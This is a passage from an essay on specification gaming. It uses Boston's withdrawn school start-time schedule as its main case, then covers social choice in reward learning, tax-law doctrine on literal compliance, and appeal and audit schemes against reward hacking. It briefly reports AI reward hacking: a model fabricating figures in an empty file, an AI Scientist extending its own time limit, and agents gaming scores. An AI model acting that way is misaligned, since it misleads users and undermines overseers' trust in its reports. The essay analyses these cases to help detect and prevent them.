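Some schools therefore have to start early and others late. A 1990 rule required schools to rotate through the three start times every five years, but nobody enforced it, and most schools kept the times they had. *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019), the MIT team's own account, reports that poorer high school students tended to start earlier than others. According to the Boston.com explainer *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017), 73 percent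 of secondary students started at or before 8 a.m., which pediatricians consider too early for teenagers. A third of elementary students finished after 4 p.m., and some walked home in the dark.

In a district survey, parents and staff liked starts between 8 and 8:30 best. But *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017), a Boston Public Schools presentation to the School Committee, reports that among 76 parents at one elementary school, every possible start time had at least one parent who liked it and at least one who disliked it. The MIT team found that even a slight rise in overall satisfaction would require many more buses.

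### How the program searched

The MIT team won the district's 2017 contest for better bus routes and start times. Its routing program assigns students to stops and links the stops into trips. For each school it prepares several sets of trips, some with fewer buses and some with shorter rides. It then chooses one set per school so that as many buses as possible can finish at one school in time to serve another.

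With start times unchanged, the routes computed by Bertsimas and colleagues needed 530 buses, while the district's hand-made routes needed 650. The district removed only 50 buses in the first year to keep the transition smooth. That saved almost $5 million, and the average ride stayed at about 23 minutes.

Choosing start times is harder. The proposed times fell every 15 minutes from 7:15 to 9:30, as the Dorchester Reporter (2017) noted, so there were ten options. Ten options for each of 125 schools give 10¹²⁵ schedules, and working out full bus routes for each one is impossible. The team therefore used a proxy for transport cost, built from pairs of schools:

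estimated cost = sum of c(S, t, S′, t′) over all pairs of schools S and S′.

Here t and t′ are the two schools' start times, and c is low if the same buses can easily serve both. If two nearby schools start at 7:30 and 8:30, a bus can drop off students at the first and then collect students for the second. If both start at 8:30, they need separate buses, so c is high.

In its simplest form, the program takes an existing schedule, picks a school at random and finds the best time for it while all the others stay fixed. It repeats this until changing any one school's time can't lower the total. A better schedule may still exist, but reaching it would require changing at least two schools' times at once. On made-up districts, several runs from random starting points gave nearly optimal results.

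A schedule chosen to save buses could have reduced Boston's fleet to 450, but the district had other goals. It wanted later starts for high schools, fewer elementary dismissals after 4 p.m., a fair distribution of start times and protection for students with special needs. Goodman reports that administrators told the School Committee these goals had taken priority over others, including "minimizing overall change in the system".

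### From approval to withdrawal

The School Committee unanimously approved the new guidelines on December 6, and the district announced each school's start time the next day. The share of secondary students starting after 8 a.m. would rise from 27 percent to over 94 percent, and the share of elementary students leaving after 4 p.m. would fall from 33 percent to 15 percent. To achieve this, 84 percent of schools would change their times, and 17 elementary schools would move by two hours or more.

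The new times would have moved the start of school for Jovani Fox's five-year-old daughter from 9:30 to 7:15 a.m. In Dorchester Reporter's *At BPS bell time meetings, pleas for compassion and incorporating feedback*, Fox, a single mother, says that her daughter would have to wake at 5 a.m. and would need paid care from 1:15 until 6 p.m. Nearly 9,000 people signed a petition against the changes. On December 22, Superintendent Tommy Chang withdrew the new times, writing that they had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended", according to Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*.

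Boston dropped its schedule before it took effect, so no one could test predictions about it the way Minnesota's legislature had tested ramp meters by switching them off. The untested predictions included the disputed claim that a 7:15 start harms young children. Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools' Proposed Bell Times*, issued with the Boston NAACP and an East Boston community group, said that no research supported such an early start, partly because almost no other American district had tried it. Officials replied that early buses were more reliable, but neither point shows how well a five-year-old learns at 7:15.

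### What opponents objected to

Much of the opposition came from a value disagreement over whose mornings mattered more. Five city councillors welcomed later high school starts but said they should not come at the expense of elementary students. But if high schools give up the early times, either other schools have to take them or the district has to pay for more buses. Krista Magnuson, a parent quoted by Citizens for Public Schools (2018), accepted the extra spending and told the School Committee to demand a bigger budget. Her position is consistent, but other families and students wanted to move money from buses to classrooms.

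Other opponents pointed to effects that the plan's stated goals left out. The plan counted savings in the district's budget, but an early dismissal could move costs to families. At one YMCA, after-school care for two children from 3:25 to 6 p.m. cost more than $700 a month. A 1:15 dismissal would add two hours and ten minutes of care a day, which at the same hourly rate is about $290 more per child each month, or $2,900 over a ten-month school year. If about 3,400 children needed the extra care, the added cost to their families would equal a $10 million saving for the district. The net cost could be much smaller, because some families would save on care before school and others would benefit from an earlier dismissal, but it can't be calculated from the district's budget alone.

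This looks like what Pan and colleagues, writing about flawed rewards, call an error of scope, similar to measuring traffic only on the highway. It also affected older children. A youth program surveyed three dozen Boston students, and all of them opposed the later high school hours. The sample is tiny, but the students had practical reasons. A late dismissal could stop them from picking up younger siblings or getting to jobs that helped support their families.

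Even people who liked the schedule could object to how the district chose it. Bay State Banner's *BPS start time process showed little respect for parents students*, an article on behalf of the Boston Education Justice Alliance, points out that officials asked parents about later high school starts but not about earlier elementary ones. The district said in November that it had engaged about 20,000 people, but more than 10,000 of those were website views. Its outreach was still substantial, with 17 meetings and survey answers from 6,365 parents. However, people who answered a question about their favourite start time had not agreed to a particular trade-off between schools.

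### Who would have gained

Joi Ito, then the director of MIT's Media Lab, first sided with the protesters and co-signed an opinion article that blamed officials, not the algorithm, for the plan. He later met the MIT team and changed his mind. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, he recalls a photograph of the protest in which nearly everyone was white, although white families made up only about 15 percent of the school population. The existing schedule favoured wealthier families, and Ito thinks most people would have considered the new one better overall if they had understood its goals.

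The photograph is weak evidence about who would have lost under the plan. Parents with inflexible jobs may have found it harder both to rearrange their mornings and to attend a protest. Schools with more disadvantaged students similarly had lower response rates in the MIT team's own survey. The civil rights groups that opposed the plan also spoke for many of the families it was meant to help.

The two sides also cited different figures on race. Goodman says in The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019) that about 54 percent of students in each major racial and ethnic group would have started between 8 and 9 a.m. under the plan. Under the existing schedule, the largest share for any group was 39 percent, for white students. But Lawyers for Civil Rights said that under the plan, more than two-thirds of Black and Latino elementary students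 and almost 80 percent of Asian elementary students would start before 8 or after 9.

Both can be right, because Goodman's figures cover all students and the others cover only elementary students. Suppose half of all students are in elementary school and a third of those start between 8 and 9. For 54 percent of all students to start in that hour, about three-quarters of the older students would have to. In every group, the plan could have helped teenagers a lot and left many younger children worse off.

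Equal shares also don't settle what counts as fair. A parent who can work from home and a parent with a fixed shift may both get a 7:15 start, but only the second may have to pay for care or risk losing a job. The civil rights groups wanted an equity analysis to count that difference. A defender of the plan could reply that cancelling it left poorer teenagers with the early starts they already had. The Boston Teachers Union welcomed the withdrawal but acknowledged that it was bad news for schools that finished after 4 p.m. and for families who had looked forward to later high school starts.

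Goodman accepts much of Ito's defence of the plan but blames the process. The contest had asked for software, but not for a way to explain trade-offs or let families try alternatives. Goodman also suggests that better explanations might have failed, since people who lose from a redistribution may object even if they understand it well. The Boston Globe published an interactive version that let readers vary cost, health and parents' preferences, but only after the district had dropped the plan.

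### San Francisco, Nashville and Louisville

Boston kept the computed bus routes, but they did not end its transport problems. The Dorchester Reporter's *LATE BUSES, LOST TIME* (2026) describes a fleet of 750 buses and one bus that arrived late more than 150 times in the previous school year. The fleet figure may include spare buses, so it doesn't show that the earlier savings disappeared.

Delarue and Martin worked with Zhen Lian on a different approach in San Francisco. According to UVA Darden, where Delarue now teaches, they replaced the detailed transport calculation with a simpler one that took tens of seconds instead of Boston's 30 minutes. The program narrowed the possibilities to a few thousand good schedules. Officials could then tick boxes in a spreadsheet to add requirements and see which schedules remained.

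San Francisco changed the start times of all 133 schools in 2021 and saved nearly $5.5 million a year. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* calls this the first such change in the United States to rely on optimization. A survey a year later suggested that most elementary school parents and staff approved. The spreadsheet may have helped, but San Francisco also had advantages that Boston lacked. A new state law required later starts, and students were returning from months of online classes, so many families had to rebuild their routines anyway.

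Nashville chose much smaller changes. Axios' *MNPS moves back school start times* (2026) reports that after months of surveys, the city's school board voted to start elementary schools 10 minutes later and high schools 20 minutes later. Most families will adjust easily, but high schools will still start at 7:25, well before the 8 a.m. threshold Boston had used.

Changing bus routes too quickly can also go badly. *AI bus route fail* (2023) discusses Louisville's school district, which used a contractor's AI to cut its bus routes from 730 to 600 in a single year, and a report called the results a "transportation disaster". That 18 percent cut was about the same as the MIT program had found possible in Boston. Boston's decision to start by removing only 50 buses looks sensible by comparison, and it shows that the district did care about gradual change with its buses.

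### Whether the objective was wrong

If the district forgot to account for the disruption from changing start times, the schedule resembles the stopped car, which scored well because its reward left out time spent waiting. But officials had considered minimizing change and ranked it below their other goals. They also reported that some schools' start times would have to shift by two hours or more. If they meant that ranking, the schedule did what they intended and isn't specification gaming. Chang's remark about unintended disruption suggests otherwise, although a superintendent facing a revolt might have written it either way.

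Ranking a goal low is also different from giving it no weight. Boston saved about $100,000 for each bus it removed. Suppose that moving a school with 300 families two hours earlier saves one bus, and that the average family would pay d dollars a year to avoid the move. Counting only these two effects, the move is worthwhile if

100,000 > 300 × d,

or when d is below about $333. People can reasonably disagree about d, but hardly anyone would set it to zero. With d at zero, an optimizer would move the school to save a single dollar, and it would have no reason to prefer the less disruptive of two schedules that were equally good in other ways.

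Rerunning the program with a limit on schedule changes could show how much this mattered. Michelle Wu, then president of the city council, proposed that no school should have to move its start time by more than an hour in a year. A high school could still move from 7:30 to 8:30, while some elementary schools moved from 8:30 to 7:30 and others from 9:30 to 8:30. If such a schedule kept nearly all the savings and later high school starts, the two-hour moves would have achieved very little, and people with quite different values could agree that the objective was faulty. If the limit made the plan much more expensive or less fair, people would have to decide how much disruption the savings and fairness were worth. Goodman expects that more stability would have meant less equity, but finding out how much less would require that rerun.

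Including disruption in the objective would not necessarily make it right, either. A large weight on stability protects families who already have good start times, even if they got those times because the district failed to enforce a rule. Disruption also fades as families adjust, while the benefits of a better schedule can last for decades. If the move in the example cost each family $1,000 once, the total would be $300,000, and the savings from running one fewer bus would cover it in three years.

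The childcare bills are a stronger reason to call the objective misspecified. They would recur every year and be hardest on low-income families, whom the plan was meant to help. Even someone who cared only about equity, and not about disruption, would need to count them.

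## Which tests separate gaming from disputed solutions

Boston's timetable would have saved real money and the School Committee had approved its goals, but the district had overlooked the childcare costs it would impose on families. Checking who would lose out might have stopped the timetable, which would have passed a check for permission alone. The table applies six such tests to twelve cases.

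| Case | Is the gain real? | Does it hold on an independent measure? | Would whoever set the task accept it? | Did anyone permit it? | Was it open? | Who loses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp meters in the 1990s | Yes | Mostly | Engineers yes, many legislators no | Yes | Yes | Drivers on short trips |
| Car blocking the ramp | For highway cars only | No, commutes get longer | No | No rule against it | Yes, in plain view | Cars on the ramp |
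| Early restrictions in the pandemic simulation | Yes, in the simulator | Depends on political cost | Depends on the goal | Yes | Yes | People restricted before they see any danger |
| Extra insulin | Yes | Better health, higher cost | Depends on the patient | Yes | Yes | Patients short of money |
| Move 37 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The move, but not the reasons | Only the opponent |
| Boat circling for points | Points only | No, it never finishes | No | Yes, under the game's rules | Not in the scores | Anyone who trusts the score |
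| Beating KataGo by passing | Yes, against its network | Not under human scoring | Researchers yes, many players no | Yes, under computer rules | Yes | Nobody |
| Empty file with invented figures | No | No | No | No | Only in the model's reasoning | The user |
| Zeros for Task 23 | Yes, for the program as written | Not if training changes the settings | A user might, an evaluator would not | No rule either way | Yes, in a public log | People comparing agents |
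| Diagonal-matrix shortcut | Yes | Yes | One team yes, another no | Depends on the benchmark | Yes | People comparing agents |
| Easy proof of problem 124 | Yes | Not for the harder version | Nobody can ask Erdős | Yes | Yes | Nobody, unless someone overstates it |
| Boston's timetable | Probably, but nobody tried it | Uncertain once childcare counts | Officials approved it, then withdrew it | Yes | School by school, only after the vote | Many families with young children |

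Asking whether the gain is real works well for the boat, which earned points without racing, but badly for the blocked ramp, because the cars on the highway really did go faster. Most exploits change something real, so someone still has to decide which changes matter.

An independent measure immediately shows that the blocked ramp is gaming, since commutes get longer. It is less helpful with the extra insulin, where the judgment depends on whether the second measure is cost or health, because a bad result on a second measure may reflect a trade-off rather than gaming.

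One test is to explain the solution to whoever set the task and see whether they accept it. OpenAI wanted a boat that raced well, so the boat that circled to collect points clearly fails. But Minnesota's engineers in the 1990s would have accepted 20-minute waits at freeway on-ramps. People who leave something out of an objective may also overlook it when they judge the result.

Testing whether the optimizer had permission is most useful when a solution is good but the optimizer had no right to choose it, as when the AI Scientist extended its own time limit. The test works poorly for the CoastRunners boat, because the game's rules allow circling.

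A disclosure test separates the empty file from METR's fast program, which works only on columns of 256 numbers and includes a comment stating that limit. But applied strictly, the test would wrongly accept the blocked car, which involved no concealment, and wrongly reject AlphaGo's Move 37, which came with no explanation.

A search for people made worse off quickly finds the drivers stuck behind the blocked car. In Boston, it would have found families with young children, but the old timetable also hurt some people, including teenagers who started school too early. Almost any choice about a shared system, including leaving it alone, makes someone worse off.

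The column on acceptance is more informative than a count of failed tests, which would not help much because the tests measure different things. Nobody involved would accept the blocked ramp, the boat or the empty file as a good solution, but people disagree about the meters, the insulin and the diagonal matrix.

### Comparing solutions under several objectives

*Correlated Proxies* compares an optimized policy with a base policy under a single true reward. To avoid choosing one party's objective over another's, the same comparison can be made with a set of true rewards, one for each objective that a reasonable party to the dispute holds. The paper does not take this step.

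Let J₁, …, Jₙ be the scores of a policy under these objectives. Compared with the base policy, a new policy π is

- a failure if Jᵢ(π) < Jᵢ(π_base) for every objective i,
- an improvement if Jᵢ(π) > Jᵢ(π_base) for every objective i,
- contested if some objectives improve and others get worse.

If a policy ties on some objectives, the others decide. Its proxy reward plays no part in the verdict.

Suppose 100 drivers are on a highway and 40 are joining it from a ramp. The base policy is an open ramp with no meter. Two parties accept the same traffic measurements, but one counts a minute at a red light like any other minute (w = 1), and the other counts it double (w = 2). Each scores a policy as

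minutes saved on the highway − w × minutes lost on the ramp.

| Policy | Saved per highway driver | Lost per ramp driver | Score if w = 1 | Score if w = 2 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light metering | 2 minutes | 1 minute | +160 | +120 | Improvement |
| Heavy metering | 3 minutes | 5 minutes | +100 | −100 | Contested |
| Blocked ramp | 4 minutes | 60 minutes | −2,000 | −4,400 | Failure |

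Under heavy metering, highway drivers save 300 minutes and ramp drivers lose 200, so the parties disagree about that policy. They agree about the other two, as would anyone who used a weight w between 1 and 2, because the score changes linearly with w.

People dispute whether heavy metering is better than an open ramp, but it is worse for both parties than light metering. So people who will never agree on the first comparison can still agree to replace heavy metering with light metering. Similarly, both sides in Boston might have preferred a timetable with smaller changes.

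This is a form of Pareto comparison, which usually ranks one option above another if it is better for at least one person and worse for nobody. By that standard, even light metering is not an improvement, because each ramp driver loses a minute. Comparing objectives instead of people allows a small loss to some drivers, as long as even the party most concerned about them thinks the gain is worth it.

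The main weakness is that someone has to decide which objectives are reasonable enough to include in the set. For a party who ignores ramp drivers (w = 0), the blocked ramp saves 400 minutes and adds no delay that the party counts. If that party belongs in the set, the blocked ramp is contested. If a party with a weight above 5 belongs in it, light metering is contested too. The share of solutions that are contested depends on how wide the set is, from none with a single objective to almost all with a wide enough set.

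Excluding w = 0 is easy to defend, since choosing that weight means ignoring 40 people. It is much harder to say when a high weight becomes unreasonable. A driver who has to get to a hospital could sincerely count a minute on the ramp as ten.

All the objectives may also leave out the same thing. Boston's officials could have weighed bus savings, teenagers' sleep and fairness in a dozen ways and preferred the new timetable every time, if none of those objectives included childcare. The comparison also doesn't test whether the optimizer had the authority to do what it did, so it could miss what was wrong with the AI Scientist's longer time limit.

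### Learning a reward from people who disagree

Social choice theory studies how to turn conflicting individual preferences into a collective decision. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that AI developers should use it to decide whose feedback to collect and how to combine it. One of their suggestions is to treat ethical principles as the voters, so that each principle ranks a model's possible answers. This is close to comparing policies under a set of objectives, except that they would then combine the rankings into one decision, even where the principles conflict.

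The decision can depend on the method of combining them. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 23 voters rank three options.

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count gives an option two points for each first-place vote and one for each second-place vote. C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant-runoff voting first eliminates C, which has the fewest first-place votes, and then A beats B by 12 votes to 11.

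One could also compare the options two at a time. A majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A, which forms a cycle. The ranked pairs method breaks the cycle by dropping the narrowest majority, A's over B, so B wins. The same votes therefore make each option the winner under one of three respectable methods. A vote on a contested solution will not settle it fairly unless people have agreed on the method first.

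AI developers often combine preferences without consciously choosing a method. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer. The reward model's score then serves as the training reward. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that with unlimited data and no restrictions on the reward model, the standard training method ranks answers by a version of the Borda count:

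Borda(y) = average, over alternative answers y′, of the share of people who prefer y to y′.

Averaging people's preferences into a learned reward tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. This may be a good compromise, but developers who call the result "human preferences" can easily forget that it is one. Someone whose view was outweighed may reasonably object to a policy that scores very well on the learned reward.

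A trained reward model can also rank two answers the wrong way round even when every person prefers the same one. Ge and colleagues proved this for reward models that score an answer by a weighted sum of its features. Such a model uses the same weights for every comparison, and weights that fit most comparisons may not fit the unanimous one.

If people usually prefer longer answers, a reward model that can see only an answer's length will learn to reward length. It will then score a 110-word answer with a serious mistake above a correct 100-word answer, even though everyone prefers the correct one. Real reward models use far more features, so such errors should be less obvious. But they matter for a comparison across objectives, because it gives a firm verdict only when all the objectives agree.

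Simple comparisons also don't show how strongly people feel. If half of all users strongly prefer answer A and the other half strongly prefer B, each answer wins half the time. The same happens if nobody cares and everyone picks at random. Only the first case is a real dispute, but a developer who collects one comparison from each person can't tell the two apart. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough, under some assumptions about the structure of preferences.

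Knowing how strongly people feel doesn't settle how to combine their interests. Suppose one answer is worth 2 to each of two people, and another is worth 3 to one and 1 to the other. The totals are equal, but under Nash welfare, which multiplies the values, the first answer scores 4 and the second 3. A developer who uses Nash welfare will therefore prefer the first answer, which treats the two people more equally.

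Some newer methods avoid combining everyone's preferences into one reward. Halpern and colleagues describe a 2025 method that fits a small collection of reward functions to people's comparisons. If 70 percent of people prefer one answer to another, the collection should favour it in about the same proportion. This could produce a set of objectives from data instead of a handwritten list. It would not show which objectives are reasonable, since some people's preferences may be cruel or ill-informed.

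Another option is to choose at random, with probabilities that reflect the disagreement. A maximal lottery sets these probabilities so that no other option or mixture of options can beat it by majority preference on average. For the 23 voters, it gives B a probability of 7/11, A 3/11 and C 1/11. Random choice is practical for a chatbot, which can vary its answers, but not for a city's school timetable, which can't change every day.

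Sometimes people don't need a common answer. A patient who wants the safest insulin treatment and one who wants the cheapest can each have their own controller. But two drivers who disagree about ramp meters do need a common answer, because they have to use the same highway.

### How tax law handles literal compliance

Legislatures faced the problem of literal compliance long before AI researchers did. People try to satisfy the rules of a tax code at the lowest cost, which is legal and often what the legislature wants. Courts must decide when a clever arrangement stops being legitimate planning. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the US Supreme Court accepted that people may reduce their taxes by lawful means, but it refused to recognize a corporate reorganization that followed the wording of the statute without any business purpose.

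Congress wrote the "economic substance" doctrine into the tax code in 2010. Where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from its effect on federal income tax. The taxpayer must also have a substantial purpose for the transaction besides that effect. For an AI system, the equivalent test would be whether a solution changes anything besides the score, and whether anyone would want it without the score.

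The Tenth Circuit's *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America* (2026) applied the doctrine to Project Soy, a four-step scheme that the telecommunications company Liberty Global carried out over four days in December 2018. The first three steps created $4.8 billion of earnings on paper for a Belgian company that Liberty Global controlled. In the last step, an affiliate sold its stake in the Belgian company to Liberty Global's British parent for a gain of $2.4 billion.

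The paper earnings allowed Liberty Global to treat this gain as a dividend and deduct all of it. Normally it would have owed tax on the paper earnings. But the 2017 tax law taxed such earnings only if the foreign company had a US shareholder on the last day of its tax year, and by then Liberty Global had sold the foreign company. Liberty Global sued for a refund of almost $110 million.

Liberty Global admitted that the first three steps did not meaningfully change its position and had no substantial purpose besides tax. It argued that it had followed the wording of the code, a point the government did not dispute on appeal, and that the doctrine was not relevant. Two of the three judges disagreed, holding that the doctrine applies when taxpayers use the code mechanically to get a benefit Congress did not intend, which is very close to the definition of specification gaming.

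The Tenth Circuit also judged the four steps together. Some might have been ordinary business transactions on their own, but if a few ordinary steps were enough to protect a scheme, tax planners could protect any scheme by adding them. The same reasoning applies to the agent that blocked a camera with a box, since each push looks harmless on its own.

Judge Eid dissented, arguing that testing transactions against the purpose of the statute gives the government a "blank check" to reject any that it dislikes. Congress sometimes wants people to act purely for tax reasons, as when it offers credits for investing in cleaner energy. Eid would therefore apply the doctrine only where the wording of a tax benefit depends on economic reality, as it does with a "loss" or a "debt". The majority agreed that Congress can reward economically meaningless transactions, but found no sign that it had meant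 to reward this one.

In August 2026, the Tenth Circuit declined to rehear the case. Three judges dissented, arguing that the majority's standard left too much to courts and the government and gave taxpayers too little clarity. They cited *Patel v. Commissioner*, a 2025 Tax Court decision that requires a judge to decide separately whether the doctrine is relevant before applying the two-part test.

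The National Taxpayers Union complains in *Liberty Global Decision Needs Full Attention of Tenth Circuit* that the tax agency's approach amounts to "I know it when I see it". McElroy, Forst and colleagues warn in *Tenth Circuit Upholds Controversial Application of the Economic Substance Doctrine* that the ruling may encourage the agency to challenge more kinds of tax planning.

The complaint about clarity is stronger in tax law than in AI research. A taxpayer needs to know in advance what an arrangement will cost, and may owe millions if a court later rejects it. When researchers decide that a simulated boat has gamed its score, they change the scoring and train a new agent. They can work with a vague standard, at least until companies start losing contracts or researchers start losing publications over a finding of "hacking".

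Britain's general anti-abuse rule, in the Finance Act 2013, gives taxpayers more benefit of the doubt. It covers only arrangements that "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action" in light of the tax rules and the circumstances. A judge who finds a scheme unreasonable must also ask whether someone else could reasonably disagree. Before using the rule, the tax authority must get an opinion from an independent advisory panel, but the opinion does not bind the courts. In its first opinion, in 2017, the panel concluded that a scheme that rewarded employees with gold bullion was not a reasonable course of action.

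The British rule resembles the comparison across several objectives. It rejects a scheme only if the scheme is unacceptable on every reasonable view, so contested schemes are allowed. The US majority instead relies on one objective, Congress's purpose. The British approach is less likely to penalize honest planners, but it arguably catches only the most blatant schemes. It also leaves the meaning of "reasonable" open, and a panel of experts may find more schemes reasonable than the people who pay for them through higher taxes would.

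### Ways to settle what the tests leave open

A coding agent that finds a faulty test, or needs more time than its limit allows, can ask someone before it acts. Asking takes little effort and addresses the complaint about authority. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models to skip tasks they could not solve, most models almost stopped making up answers when given an empty task file.

Asking a person works only if the optimizer notices that there is a question and the person can judge the answer. The blocked car could not ask, and a Go professional in 2016 might well have told AlphaGo not to play Move 37. Frequent questions also defeat the purpose of using an agent, so it makes sense for the agent to ask only before actions that are hard to reverse or that affect people who did not set the task.

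A trial may help when nobody can judge a solution in advance. Minnesota's shutdown of its meters gave both sides evidence that neither could easily dismiss, and the state could turn the meters back on. The parties should agree beforehand on what to measure. Otherwise each side can pick the result it likes afterwards, as someone could have done in Minnesota by counting only travel time and fuel.

Trials suit some disputes better than others. Eight weeks is enough to measure traffic speeds but not how well children learn. A trial of Boston's timetable would have caused much of the disruption parents feared, since they would have had to rearrange work and childcare. A short trial would also have measured the timetable when the disruption was at its worst.

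A vote can settle a value disagreement that measurements leave open, but people may exaggerate to get their way. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, two people rate an option 6 out of 10, and a third thinks it deserves a 3. The average is 5. If the third person reports 0 instead, the average falls to 4, closer to what that person wanted. Using the median, or middle rating, removes this incentive because the result is 6 either way.

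The median would still be 6 if the third person faced ruin, so a majority with mild preferences can outvote a minority with a great deal to lose. An appeal can protect such a minority. Someone like Jovani Fox, whose five-year-old would have had to wake at 5 a.m., could ask for an exception or point out a problem the planners had missed, without defeating the whole plan. But people with time and confidence are more likely to appeal.

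The result of a vote or survey depends on who takes part. Conitzer and colleagues suggest borrowing the methods used to select citizens' assemblies, small groups that represent a whole population. Those methods would probably have given Boston a better picture of public opinion than its survey or the protests did. Someone would still have had to decide whether the population included only parents, or also students, bus drivers and taxpayers.

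One can also treat reward hacking in AI training as a problem of institutional design and borrow procedures from courts, such as a right of appeal. A model given an impossible task can often earn a reward only by cheating. If it could appeal, it could instead report that a file is missing or a test is wrong, and attach evidence for a separate checker to verify.

Models might then appeal whenever a task was hard. To discourage this, trainers could have the model state the probability p that its appeal will succeed, and charge it a penalty of

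(p − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the appeal succeeds and 0 if it fails. Suppose the true chance is 30 percent. A model that states 0.3 pays 0.21 on average, and one that states 0.9 pays 0.57, so the model does best by giving its honest estimate. Trainers would also have to include some tasks that they know are impossible and penalize models that fail to appeal. Otherwise a model could avoid the penalty by never appealing.

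After each task, the model could also report any shortcuts it took, while a checker with an archive of earlier hacks independently looks for them. If the two reports conflict, a more thorough and expensive checker reviews the case, and a person decides the hardest ones. Random audits are also necessary because the model and the checker may miss the same hack, or the model may have learned what the checker overlooks.

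With such a system, trainers could mark a disputed attempt as unresolved instead of calling it a success or a failure, leave it out of training and look at it later. That would have been sensible for the zeros for Task 23, because rewarding them would have taught the model to look for flaws in the benchmark, and punishing them would have taught it to ignore a correct simplification.

More checkers make cheating harder, but they can't settle what an ambiguous task means if nobody has decided. They may all agree on a reading that the task's users would reject, and the final judge can be wrong too. It also matters who appoints that judge. In Minnesota, an elected legislature could overrule the engineers, whereas in most AI training the final judge works for the company building the model.
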